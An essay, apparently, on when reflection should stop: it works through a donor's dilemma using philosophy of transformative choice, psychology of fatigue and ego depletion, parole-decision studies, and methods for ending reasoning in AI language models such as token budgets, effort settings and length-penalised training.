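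The bottom row scores each outcome by the values she would actually have in it. This is a less neutral compromise than it looks, because the result depends on how the two scales compare. If the later scores were twice as high, the loss of 0.5 would become a gain of 4. Scoring this way also favours any process that leaves her easily pleased.

The conflict is general. Let *U*₀ be her present values and *a*₀ the best act by them, and let *U_k* be the values she holds after result *k* and *a_k* the best act by those. If reflection teaches her no facts, then

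$$\sum_k P(k)\,[U_0(a_k)-U_0(a_0)]\le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k P(k)\,[U_k(a_k)-U_k(a_0)]\ge 0.$$

A change of values can never be an improvement by her present values, because she already has the best act by that standard. Nor can it be a loss by her later values, since the act she would then choose is the best by those. A long talk with the wisest person she knows would therefore gain her nothing by her present values, and even hypnosis would be acceptable by her later ones.

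Knowing how likely she is to change doesn't help either. If the chance were one in ten, the loss would be 0.5 and the gain 0.7. To get a verdict, she has to decide how much weight *w* to give the later values. If the scales are comparable, reflection is worth

$$0.5\,[7w-5(1-w)],$$

which is positive when *w* is above 5/12, or about 0.42. The theory of metareasoning doesn't tell her what *w* should be.

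### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul made such changes a major topic with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul means experiences that change a person's core preferences or aims and also teach her what something is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. A person can't know beforehand what having a child will be like, and she can't assume that she will judge it by her current values.

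Paul's solution is for the person to ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of the book, Bykvist (2015) objects that many people, himself included, don't care about such discoveries. He also points out that evidence about how other people responded can support reasonable probabilities, even for someone who can't imagine the experience. He thinks the harder problem is that some choices change our deepest values. The donor's case supports this view, because she knows every score and probability and still has no verdict.

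Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether someone who foresees such a change should go only by the preferences she has beforehand. They note that her preferences about what to prefer may change too, so she can't settle the question just by consulting those. They also observe that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had. Presumably those parents would have felt the same about a different child, so being glad of a change afterwards is weak evidence that it was an improvement.

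Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, argues that cases like Paul's, where something that follows from a choice transforms the chooser, don't raise difficulties for standard theories of rational choice. Chang contrasts them with cases where the choice itself makes someone a different person. If a standard theory always goes by present preferences, its answer for the donor is to avoid the month of reflection, but the donor could still ask why her later preferences count for nothing.

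### Whose values should count?

A moral realist, who thinks some moral views are true whatever anyone believes, would say I have described the case wrongly. If the donor trusts reflection to find the truth and expects it to favour the later view half the time, she should already have a credence of one half in that view. The nets are then worth 6 and the campaign 7, so she should fund the campaign even without reflecting. Reflection would raise her expected score to 9.5, a gain of 2.5. If she still values the nets at 10 and the campaign at 5, she must think reflection would mislead her. For the realist, then, the case depends on how reliable moral inquiry is, and the donor should stop when further inquiry is no longer worth the time and effort.

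Someone who doubts that there is a moral truth can appeal to idealized values, the values a person would hold after reflecting under specified good conditions. On this view, the donor's present values already include a wish to be corrected. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a man who is about to buy a grand piano but would give the $10,000 to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. He might well think he had changed his mind because he now saw the situation properly.

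The weight *w* then becomes the donor's probability that a change in her values would be the kind of correction she wants. If that probability is 0.8, reflection is worth 2.3 points, and if it is 0.3, reflection loses her 0.7 points. She should stop when further reflection is too likely to distort her values, even if she has plenty of time left.

A third kind of donor wants to keep her present values. She gives no weight to the values she might hold later and refuses the month of reflection, though she will still look up facts and check her arithmetic. This protects her from manipulation, but it would also have kept a sincere defender of slavery from being persuaded by the arguments against it.

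It is also harder than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that love can transform people through small steps, none of them transformative by itself. Reading can do the same. If each article has a 1 per cent chance of replacing the donor's values, her expected loss from each one is only 0.05 points by her present standard, and she might accept that for the facts she learns. After 69 articles, there is about a 50 per cent chance that her values have changed.

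### Which reflection deserves trust?

The appeal to idealized values works only if the donor can say which conditions are good. Carlsmith, who had leaned towards this view, finds a problem with each of the obvious ways to choose them.

A being that met the requirement of full information would be very unlike any human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny mirror-like machines. This being can't explain to him why that is good, and says it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, and he isn't sure whether preferring the puppies would be a mistake. More facts also might not resolve his conflicts between values.

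He could instead use whatever process he now endorses, but he may be torn between several, and he may be wrong about the one he prefers. Or he could use the process he would endorse after reflecting well, but then he needs to know what reflecting well means. Many bad processes would also leave him approving of them afterwards. One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists, who would then think that reading it had been good for them.

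The same problem makes it hard to say when ideal reflection is finished. Suppose Carlsmith's values are whatever ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. He asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checking. Every limit looks arbitrary, because a longer process might correct a mistake in the shorter one.

Carlsmith concludes that nobody can keep trying to approximate an ideal self forever, and that a person must partly create who she is by choosing. She can treat her imagined later selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each of them. This seems right, and it means that stopping is partly a commitment, not only a prediction about where further thought would lead. But it doesn't settle when the donor should make that commitment.

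### When to defer to later thought

Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), the last of nine posts defending moral anti-realism, is more specific about timing. It starts from the familiar test that reflecting now is worthwhile if the clarity it brings is worth more than the best alternative use of the time. The result depends partly on how a person reflects. Someone with a conservative strategy protects some of her convictions, so she knows roughly where her thinking will lead and can make progress quickly. An open-minded person tries not to favour any view yet. She may learn more, but she can get stuck because she isn't sure how to reason about values.

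Gloor thinks that neither strategy is best for everyone and that an open-minded person must eventually become more conservative to reach a conclusion. He also points out that nobody can put off every judgment. The donor has to decide whom to talk to, what to read and whether to visit the shed, and each decision may affect what she concludes. If she trusts herself to make those judgments, she may be able to trust some of her direct judgments about hens and children too.

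He lists good and bad reasons for deferring to later reflection. Deferring makes sense if someone has tried to form a view and is still unsure, or if she suspects she is missing large parts of the question. It makes less sense if she has never practised forming views, since it will then always seem too early to form one. Settling a question early can be reasonable if she can't help being convinced and understands rival views well enough to pass for one of their supporters, or if she distrusts her ability to resist unwanted drift. But she shouldn't settle early just because she thinks a rational person must have precise values.

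Gloor also replies to an argument for always reflecting more. The argument is that if all good reflection leads to one answer, a person who stops early misses it, and if it doesn't, she loses nothing by continuing. Gloor accepts this for someone who has no convictions. If nets and the campaign were each worth 7 by the donor's present values, changing those values would lose her nothing by that standard. But if she already cares more about the nets, she has something to lose, and the loss grows with the strength of her conviction.

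### When reflection has no end state

Gloor and Carlsmith both think reflection might never settle, or might reach different conclusions on different occasions. Gloor compares this to studying athletic fitness and finding that marathon runners and sprinters are fit in different ways. Further study of the word "fitness" won't show which kind to train for.

The donor may still be able to stop, because only her decision has to settle, as it did when three different weights all favoured nets. Suppose the campaign is worth 20 times the weight she gives to a hen's misery, and that weight keeps changing between 0.2 and 0.6, so the campaign's value ranges from 4 to 12. If the nets are worth 15, she buys nets whatever the weight and can stop for this year. If the nets are worth 10, her decision changes whenever the weight crosses 0.5, so she needs a deadline and a gift that leaves next year's choice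 open.

Reflection can rule out some options even if it never identifies a best one. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. The donor can likewise stop considering any option that none of her plausible later selves would choose and spend her remaining time on the others.

### When the order of arguments matters

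Gloor mentions a model in which a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she brings her views into balance. In such a model, the arguments she hears first have the most influence.

Suppose the donor starts with a weight of 0.5, and the nets are worth 10, so the charities are tied. The argument for hens would raise the weight by 0.2 and an opposing argument would lower it by 0.2, but whichever comes second has half its normal effect. She ends at 0.6 and funds the campaign if she hears the argument for hens first, but ends at 0.4 and buys nets if she hears it second.

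More reading wouldn't correct this. If the two sides keep alternating and each new argument has half the effect of the one before, she settles at about 0.63 or 0.37, depending on which side went first. Either way, her decision soon stops changing, so a donor who waits only for a stable decision would stop with false confidence.

A better rule here is to stop when people with different starting points agree. She can't forget what she has read, but she can talk to a friend who read the arguments in the opposite order. If the nets were worth 15, both would buy nets, whether the weight was 0.63 or 0.37. If they still disagree after each has heard everything the other has, more of the same reading probably won't help, and she will have to choose or divide the money.

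Agreement counts for less when people started from similar views. If ten friends began with the same book, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to ten. Gloor says that the ethical views of effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, cluster by place and reflect what they read first.

### When a new consideration appears

When the donor lists the possible results of an inquiry, she can't include an idea that has never occurred to her. For example, she may have compared caged hens with uncaged ones but never asked whether it is good or bad for a hen to exist. If the campaign makes eggs more expensive and farmers breed fewer hens, her answer to that question could change which charity she prefers.

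She can set aside some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but she can't score it. If she has no idea which way it would push her, it doesn't favour either charity today, but it gives her a reason to avoid gifts she can't change later.

Wei Dai, commenting on Gloor's post, asks how it can be safe to form moral convictions when intelligence-enhancing technologies may one day reveal many new arguments. Gloor replies that a conviction is little more than high confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that one can still abandon it. He would leave questions about consciousness open, since they are confusing and not very urgent. But he thinks a person may as well decide now how far to live for others, because that choice is urgent and she can already find the main arguments. On this approach, the donor stops reflecting when a decision is urgent and she has good reason to think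 her list of considerations is nearly complete.

She also needs to know when to reopen a question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, study a similar problem in an artificial task where a learner predicts labels that have known answers. When its simple rules fail, it can pay to consider a richer set. Let *p* be the probability that it needs the richer set and *H* the number of predictions left. If it needs the richer set, staying with the simple rules loses Δ per prediction. If it doesn't, switching loses δ per prediction. With *c* as the price of switching, the switch is worth

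$$H\,[p\Delta-(1-p)\delta]-c.$$

If *p* is 0.6, Δ is 1, δ is 0.2 and *c* is 4, switching loses 1.4 when five predictions remain and gains 6.4 when 20 remain. So a learner with few predictions left can be right to keep its rules even if it believes they are probably inadequate. Li and colleagues also find that waiting for the next case has no value if every explanation predicts the same result for it.

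By analogy, the donor has more reason to rethink her whole approach if she will make many more gifts. Cases on which all her candidate views agree won't help her choose between them. But the learner knows what the richer rules are and how likely they are to apply, while the donor doesn't have this information about an idea she hasn't met. She can at least count how often an entirely new consideration changed where she gave in past years, and use that to decide how soon to reconsider her approach.

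## What ends human reflection?

The donor may stop because the tax year is ending, she is tired after a day at work, she feels that she is going round in circles, or she is sick of not knowing. She probably won't have calculated the value of another hour. A deadline limits how long she can think, and tiredness may make each further hour harder. Going round in circles is some evidence that another hour won't help. But being sick of not knowing isn't evidence about the value of more thought, because she could feel that way just before reading the article that would change her mind.

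The psychologist Arie Kruglanski called this last cause the need for closure, meaning the wish for a definite answer and a dislike of ambiguity. *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), which he wrote with Donna Webster, describes how this need leads people to "seize" on an early answer and then "freeze", holding on to it when new information arrives. Some people have a stronger need for closure than others, but noise, time pressure and fatigue can raise it in anyone, so the causes of stopping tend to reinforce each other. Having to justify a judgment to other people tends to lower the need for closure.

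Kruglanski also distinguished wanting any answer from wanting a particular one. If the donor wants any answer, she will tend to keep the first one she reaches, so the order in which she reads matters even more. If she wants the answer to be nets because she would rather not think about where her eggs come from, she may keep reading while the campaign is ahead and stop once nets are ahead. Suppose each article is equally likely to favour either charity, and she stops as soon as more articles have favoured nets than the campaign. There is a 75 per cent chance that she will have stopped and chosen nets by the ninth article, even though the arguments were evenly balanced.

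### What the feeling of effort might measure

In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that mental effort is a feeling about opportunity cost. *When do we experience effort?* quotes them calling it "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs – especially the opportunity cost" of continuing a task. On their account, a person can do only a few demanding mental tasks at once, so her brain keeps comparing the present task with other uses of the same capacity. The better the alternatives look, the more effortful the task feels.

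Daydreaming is always available as an alternative. *Feeling the force* explains that, on this theory, a hard memory task feels more effortful than an easy one because it leaves less room to daydream at the same time. The theory also predicts that when someone keeps working for a fixed reward, the balance between what she gives up and what she gains gets steadily worse, so she feels more tired and withdraws effort, although she hasn't used anything up.

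Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published a related theory in the same year. They were interested in cognitive control, the mental work of overriding habits and keeping attention on a task. On their theory, the brain chooses what to control and how intensely, and picks the option with the highest expected value of control. For an intensity *x* and possible outcomes *i*, this is

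$$\mathrm{EVC}(x)=\sum_i P(i\mid x)\,\mathrm{Value}(i)-\mathrm{Cost}(x).$$

The formula has the same form as the value of computation, but it is meant to describe what brains do, and its cost term is the cost of exerting control.

Suppose the donor gains 10*ex* from an evening's reading, where *x* is how hard she concentrates and *e* is how much concentrating helps. The effort subtracts *kx*² from that gain. Her net gain is greatest when *x* is 5*e*/*k*. If *e* is 0.8 and *k* is 2, the best level is 2. It falls to 1 if a hard day at work doubles *k*, or if *e* halves because she has begun to doubt that reading helps. An observer who saw her attention drift couldn't tell which had happened, and she might not know either.

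Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested the two parts of the benefit separately. Their participants exerted more control when good performance paid more and when it made more difference to whether they got paid. So people respond to whether their effort is likely to work, as the theory predicts. The theory's claims about the brain are less secure. They centre on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, and Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, report that researchers still disagree about what that region does.

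A third account attributes the difficulty of sustaining control to brain chemistry. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had one group do demanding mental tasks for roughly a working day and another do easier versions. According to Möller's (2022) summary of the brain scans in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, the demanding work left people with more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in control, but not in a visual region used for comparison. Nerve cells use glutamate to signal each other, and it may be toxic if it builds up outside them. Wiehler's team suggested that control becomes harder through the day because the brain has to recycle glutamate. People who did the demanding work also became more impulsive, shifting towards rewards that came sooner or took less effort.

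The evidence for this account is indirect, because the scans estimate the total glutamate in a region, while the hypothesis is about glutamate outside the cells. More recently, *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* compared people's willingness to do hard mental work with the chemistry of a different part of the frontal cortex. People with intermediate glutamate levels exerted the most effort, which suggests that the relation between glutamate and effort isn't simple. Higher levels of lactate and aspartate went with a stronger dislike of effort. But these were differences between people, so they don't show what happens to one person over a long day.

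### What would tell the accounts apart

The expected-value theory is compatible with both of the others because it requires thinking to have some downside, which could come from either lost opportunities or glutamate. An experimenter could distinguish between the other two theories by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If effort tracks lost opportunities | If effort tracks a chemical by-product |
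|---|---|---|
| Take away the phone, keep the same work | Less fatigue | No change |
| Harder work earlier in the day, same task and alternatives now | No change, unless rest has become more valuable | More fatigue |

Wiehler's experiment comes close to the second row, and its result favours the chemical account. Defenders of the opportunity-cost account can plausibly reply that rest is worth more after a hard day, but their account is hard to refute if they can always revalue the alternatives. The first row would test it better.

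Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, tested causation by temporarily disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex with brain stimulation. Afterwards, people were less willing to work for a given reward, but according to the researchers' model, they also became less fatigued as they exerted more effort. The region seems to contribute to both effort and fatigue, though the experiment doesn't show what makes control there effortful.

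People may stop reflecting for several reasons at once. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines energy use, lost opportunities and the brain's limited capacity for parallel work. In the model, the units that do the work also weaken as they are used. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, model a brain that saves energy long before it runs short. On that view, a person could feel tired with plenty of energy left.

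### Does willpower run out?

An older theory holds that people have a limited supply of self-control. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" for the state of having used some of it up. If they were right, a donor who spent the afternoon resisting cakes would have less self-control left for thinking about hens that evening.

Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the usual test of ego depletion. Half the participants first do a task that requires self-control, and the other half do a similar task that doesn't. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse. Researchers report the gap as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

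Early results for depletion looked strong, but the effect was close to zero when other researchers corrected for the fact that small studies with striking results are more likely to be published. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a meta-analysis that pooled 198 tests from 83 studies. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, give its result before this correction as a *d* of 0.62, which would mean that the average depleted person did worse than about 73 per cent of the other group.

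Psychologists then ran the test in 23 laboratories at once, with the analysis fixed in advance. Hagger and Chatzisarantis reported on this work in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), and Drummond and Philipp explain the design in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (2017). Participants did an easy or a difficult task involving the letter "e", then a second task in which they had to resist a distracting response on some trials. The researchers measured how quickly and steadily they responded.

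Dang (2016), in a commentary on the replication, objected that the first task might not have depleted anyone. In Baumeister's original version, people first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to override it. The replication skipped the habit-forming stage, so the task required much less self-control.

*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) used different tasks in 12 laboratories. Participants first did the Stroop task, naming the ink colour of words that may spell a different colour, and then had to look away from a signal that naturally draws the eye. This time the effect was small but statistically significant.

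Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) reported the largest test in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Kathleen Vohs had helped to develop the theory, which makes it hard to accuse her of bias against it. Each of 36 laboratories used one of two procedures, and the combined effect wasn't statistically significant. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under a modest effect size of around 0.3.

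| Test | Laboratories | Participants | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |

Excluding the participants who may have responded at random raises the middle figure to 0.16. Even then, the average depleted person would do worse than only about 56 per cent of the other group. Englert and Bertrams argue that the largest test neither supports nor refutes the theory, because they doubt its tasks were valid tests of it. But if the effect appears in a laboratory only under such careful conditions, it is unlikely to be the main reason people give up on hard questions.

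The failure of these tests doesn't show that mental fatigue is imaginary, because a laboratory exercise may tire people much less than a day of hard work. Vohs and colleagues found a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, but this result was exploratory and needs a fresh test.

### Parole decisions before and after a break

The best-known evidence that tired experts decide differently comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. The judges had more than 20 years' experience on average and spent about six minutes on each case. Two food breaks divided their day into three sessions. They granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end.

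Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, making them more likely to leave things as they are by keeping the prisoner in prison. They cite a similar pattern among German car buyers, who accepted the manufacturer's default features more often late in a long series of choices. Refusals also looked easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

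Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that the order of cases wasn't random. After interviewing lawyers, a parole judge and others involved, they argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole at any time of day.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found a subtler problem by simulating a judge who never gets tired. She hears cases in random order and rules in the prisoner's favour 36 per cent of the time, but she won't start a case that looks too long to finish before her break. With five minutes left, she could fit in 12 per cent of the favourable cases and 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones, so about one in eight of the cases she could still hear would end favourably. She starts the next session with the long case she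 put off, which pushes the success rate at that point above 36 per cent. The simulation produced a drop in favourable rulings similar to the real one, even though the judge never changed how she decided.

This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about that case in advance. When Glöckner simulated the rulings without that foresight, favourable rulings dropped by only about 15 per cent, and only after he discarded the last 5 per cent of cases, as the 2011 study had, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before.

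Two of the original researchers have since studied the same setting with new data. In the discussion paper *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings and found that the parole rate fell from 60 per cent to around 30 per cent. Each place further from the break lowered a prisoner's chance by 1.4 percentage points, so the tenth prisoner's chance was about 12 points lower than the first's. Later prisoners had lawyers less often, but the decline appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers. It was somewhat smaller but persisted when the researchers left out the first three or last three cases of each session.

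Case order therefore seems likely to have a real effect, though a much smaller one than the famous one, and independent researchers should check it elsewhere. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges that found the opposite pattern, with earlier applicants doing worse. Hunger or a worsening mood could also explain the parole results.

It is less clear that fatigue made the judges stop deliberating sooner. If it had, later cases should have been shorter, but Meier and colleagues found almost no relation between a case's place in the session and its length. The judges seem to have spent about as long on late cases as on early ones but decided them differently. Prisoners who were released because they happened to appear early were less likely to return to prison than similar prisoners who were not released, so refusal was not as safe as it may have seemed.

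### How well do people choose when to stop?

People can adjust how certain they want to be before they decide. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes one proposed mechanism for this adjustment but accepts that there is substantial evidence people make it. Incentives also affect how much certainty people want. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reports that people tend to answer faster when good performance earns a reward, and more slowly and accurately when poor performance brings a penalty. By analogy, a donor who dreads making a mistake may think for longer than one who hopes to do good, even with the same amount at stake.

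Rakefet Ackerman found in 2014 that this standard falls as people work. In *The Diminishing Criterion Model for Metacognitive Regulation of Time Investment*, participants solved problems with known answers. The longer they spent on a problem, the less confidence they required before answering.

This may be sensible, even if it can look like giving up. Suppose someone can't solve half of all puzzles, and has a 20 per cent chance per minute of solving any of the others. Solving a puzzle earns 100 points more than guessing, and she loses 3 points for each minute she spends. Her first minute has a 10 per cent chance of success, so its expected gain is 10 points, well above the 3 she loses. If she still has no solution after eight minutes, the puzzle is probably one she can't solve, and the next minute has less than a 3 per cent chance of success, which no longer justifies losing 3 points. She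 should now guess, although guessing at the start would have been a mistake.

In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning* (2022), Frederick Callaway and his colleagues compared human planning with an optimal model. They used mouse movements to track which future rewards people looked at before choosing a route. People planned differently for different kinds of problem, broadly as the model did, and no single rule of thumb explained their behaviour as well. They also departed from the model in systematic ways, which the researchers thought might reflect mental limits that the model left out.

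People behave similarly outside the laboratory. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* finds that players think longer about positions where thinking is worth more. Chess players get a result after every game, and people in planning experiments see what their routes earn, but the donor gets no such feedback on moral questions.

### Where fatigue goes wrong as a stopping rule

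Fatigue has some of the features of a good stopping rule. It grows as a task goes on, and people will work harder despite it if the reward is high enough. If fatigue signals that the donor has better uses for her time, or that she is really thinking less well, she has reason to heed it. Suppose an hour of reading is worthwhile only if it improves her gift by more than 2 units of value, and it adds 3 when she is fresh but only 1 when she is tired. Then she should stop tonight and read on Saturday, when she is rested.

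But the feeling can mislead people about how much effort a task requires. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people doing a demanding memory task tended to rate it as less effortful as it went on, while their discomfort grew. Their discomfort, but not their effort ratings, predicted whether they would be willing to do the task again. Moral reflection can be uncomfortable for reasons unrelated to the effort of thinking. The donor may want to stop reading about cages because the descriptions upset her, or because she suspects she will have to change what she eats. If she treats that discomfort as tiredness, she will stop soonest on the questions where an honest answer would require the most from her.

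Fatigue can also come from work that has nothing to do with the question. A parole judge's tenth case is no less important because she has just heard nine others. Being tired gives her a reason to take a break, but not to think the tenth prisoner should stay in prison. A long day at the office likewise gives the donor no evidence about how much a hen's misery matters.

Her preferences may be less reliable when she is tired, too. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) gave some people 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work while others watched relaxing videos, and found that fatigue made people's choices about uncertain gains and losses less stable. Those choices were about money, and nobody knows whether fatigue makes moral views unstable in the same way. If it does, the donor's view at eleven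 at night may partly reflect her tiredness, and she should check whether she still holds it in the morning before she sends the £5,000.

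## What ends an AI system's reasoning?

A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace one token at a time until it produces a special token that closes the trace, or until something outside the model cuts it off. Unlike a person, it doesn't stop because of tiredness or other obligations. Developers can influence when the trace ends by setting a limit, training the model to close its trace sooner, or attaching a second program that reads the trace and stops it.

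### Token budgets and context limits

The simplest stopping rule is a token budget, an external limit on how many tokens a model may use for reasoning. Every model also has a context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once, which limits the length of its reasoning even if nobody sets a budget. Like the donor's deadline, both limits apply regardless of how the reasoning is going.

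A trace that hits the token limit may contain no answer. The usual remedy is budget forcing, in which the software closes the trace and prompts the model for a final answer. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) measured how much this helps Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per problem, the model scored 93.89 per cent when they counted unfinished responses as wrong and 95.23 per cent when they forced an answer.

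Lowering the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced accuracy to 87.70 per cent, even with forced answers, while average use fell only from 4,829 tokens to 3,115. A cap doesn't shorten the reasoning on easy problems, which finish before reaching it, so the whole reduction comes from traces that are still running at the limit.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, instead cut each reasoning trace from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to a fixed fraction of its length. Keeping the first three quarters preserved over 90 per cent of the answers that had been right, keeping half preserved roughly three quarters of them, and keeping a quarter preserved nearly half. Cutting also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Han and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little, but that seems true only of the last quarter of a trace, since cutting traces in half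 lost about a quarter of the right answers.

### Effort settings

Commercial developers have been replacing numerical budgets with named levels of effort. Docker's documentation shows that Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a number of tokens, while Gemini 3 takes a level from "minimal" to "high". OpenAI's models also take levels, and the newest accept anything from "none" to "max". Anthropic deprecated its fixed thinking budget on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and now recommends its effort setting for controlling how deeply a model thinks.

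Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels. At "low", the model thinks as little as possible and skips thinking on simple tasks. "Medium" is the default on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and "high" is the default on most other models. The two highest levels are "xhigh", for extended exploration, and "max", which puts no constraint on length. At every level, the model can still skip thinking on a particular request.

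AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which documents the same models on Amazon's cloud service, calls effort "soft guidance". The setting influences when a model stops but doesn't determine it, so the number of tokens used can vary a good deal from one question to the next. Someone who picks "high" also hasn't specified how much better the answer must get to justify another 1,000 tokens.

### The token that closes the trace

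At each position in the trace, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The closing token is one of them, so the trace can end wherever that token has a real chance of being drawn. This procedure doesn't require an estimate of whether more reasoning would help.

Reinforcement learning shapes these probabilities. In the usual set-up, the model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program grades them. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely, including the closing token at the place where it occurred. The model thus acquires learned stopping, a tendency to end reasoning at some points and not others. If the grade depends only on the final answer, training reinforces the unnecessary tokens in a correct attempt along with the useful ones.

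This encourages overthinking, which means continuing to reason when the improvement in the answer no longer justifies the extra computation. Brown and colleagues found that in 87.8 per cent of its traces on MATH-500, Qwen3-4B reached a correct answer early and never changed it. In these traces, it typically got there about a fifth of the way through. But only someone with the full trace and the right answer can see that the rest was redundant. While the model is writing, an unnecessary check looks the same as one that will catch a mistake.

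Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for a usable stopping signal that models already carry. Their search method keeps several partial traces going at once and extends each with its likeliest next tokens. It then keeps the traces with the highest average log-probability, which for a trace of *k* tokens is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

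where *x* is the question, *yᵢ* is the *i*th token and π is the probability the model gives it. They compared this with a search that ranks traces by the probability of the newest token alone. The table shows results for a DeepSeek model on 100 problems from MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search by newest token | 79% | 2,129 |
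| Search by whole trace | 92% | 2,609 |

Searching by the whole trace made responses shorter and more accurate. When the closing token appeared in this search, it tended to rank first among the candidates. The other search often accepted low-probability closing tokens, and its accuracy rose to 89 per cent when Huang and colleagues required the token to rank in the top half.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models "implicitly know" when to stop. A more cautious reading is that when a search compares whole reasoning traces, the model gives higher probability to concise, sound ones. Ordinary sampling generates only one trace, so it never makes this comparison.

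The SAGE method runs this search one reasoning step at a time. When it was used to train models, two of the eight attempts at each problem came from SAGE and the other six from ordinary sampling. Qwen3-8B originally averaged 5,640 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 94.4 per cent. Standard reinforcement learning brought this to 4,470 tokens and 93.6 per cent, and adding SAGE brought it to 3,015 tokens and 95.0 per cent. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, SAGE training cut the length from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, while accuracy fell from 67.3 to 66.6 per cent. So training can turn much of the hidden signal into ordinary stopping behaviour. SAGE made training moderately slower, with a smaller model taking 30.2 hours instead of 27.1.

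### Charging for length

The more direct approach is to make length part of the reward. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, did this by adapting Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question *x* with right answer *y*, they gave a trace *z* the reward

$$R = \log \pi(y\mid x,z)-\log \pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\log \ell(z).$$

The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the log-probability of the right answer. The last is a penalty for its length, ℓ(*z*), and De Sabbata and colleagues set γ to 0.1. With natural logarithms, doubling the length adds about 0.07 to the penalty. Doubling is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability of the right answer by more than about 7 per cent of its previous value, for example from 50 per cent to above 53.6. Doubling adds the same penalty at 100 tokens as at 1,000, so each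 extra token adds less as the trace grows.

In one study, researchers sampled four reasoning traces for each question, kept the highest-scoring one that reached the right answer, trained the model on these, and repeated the process. Three small models trained this way wrote 20 to 37 per cent fewer tokens than with the comparison methods, at similar accuracy, on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. These traces averaged 100 to 200 tokens, while current reasoning models often write thousands.

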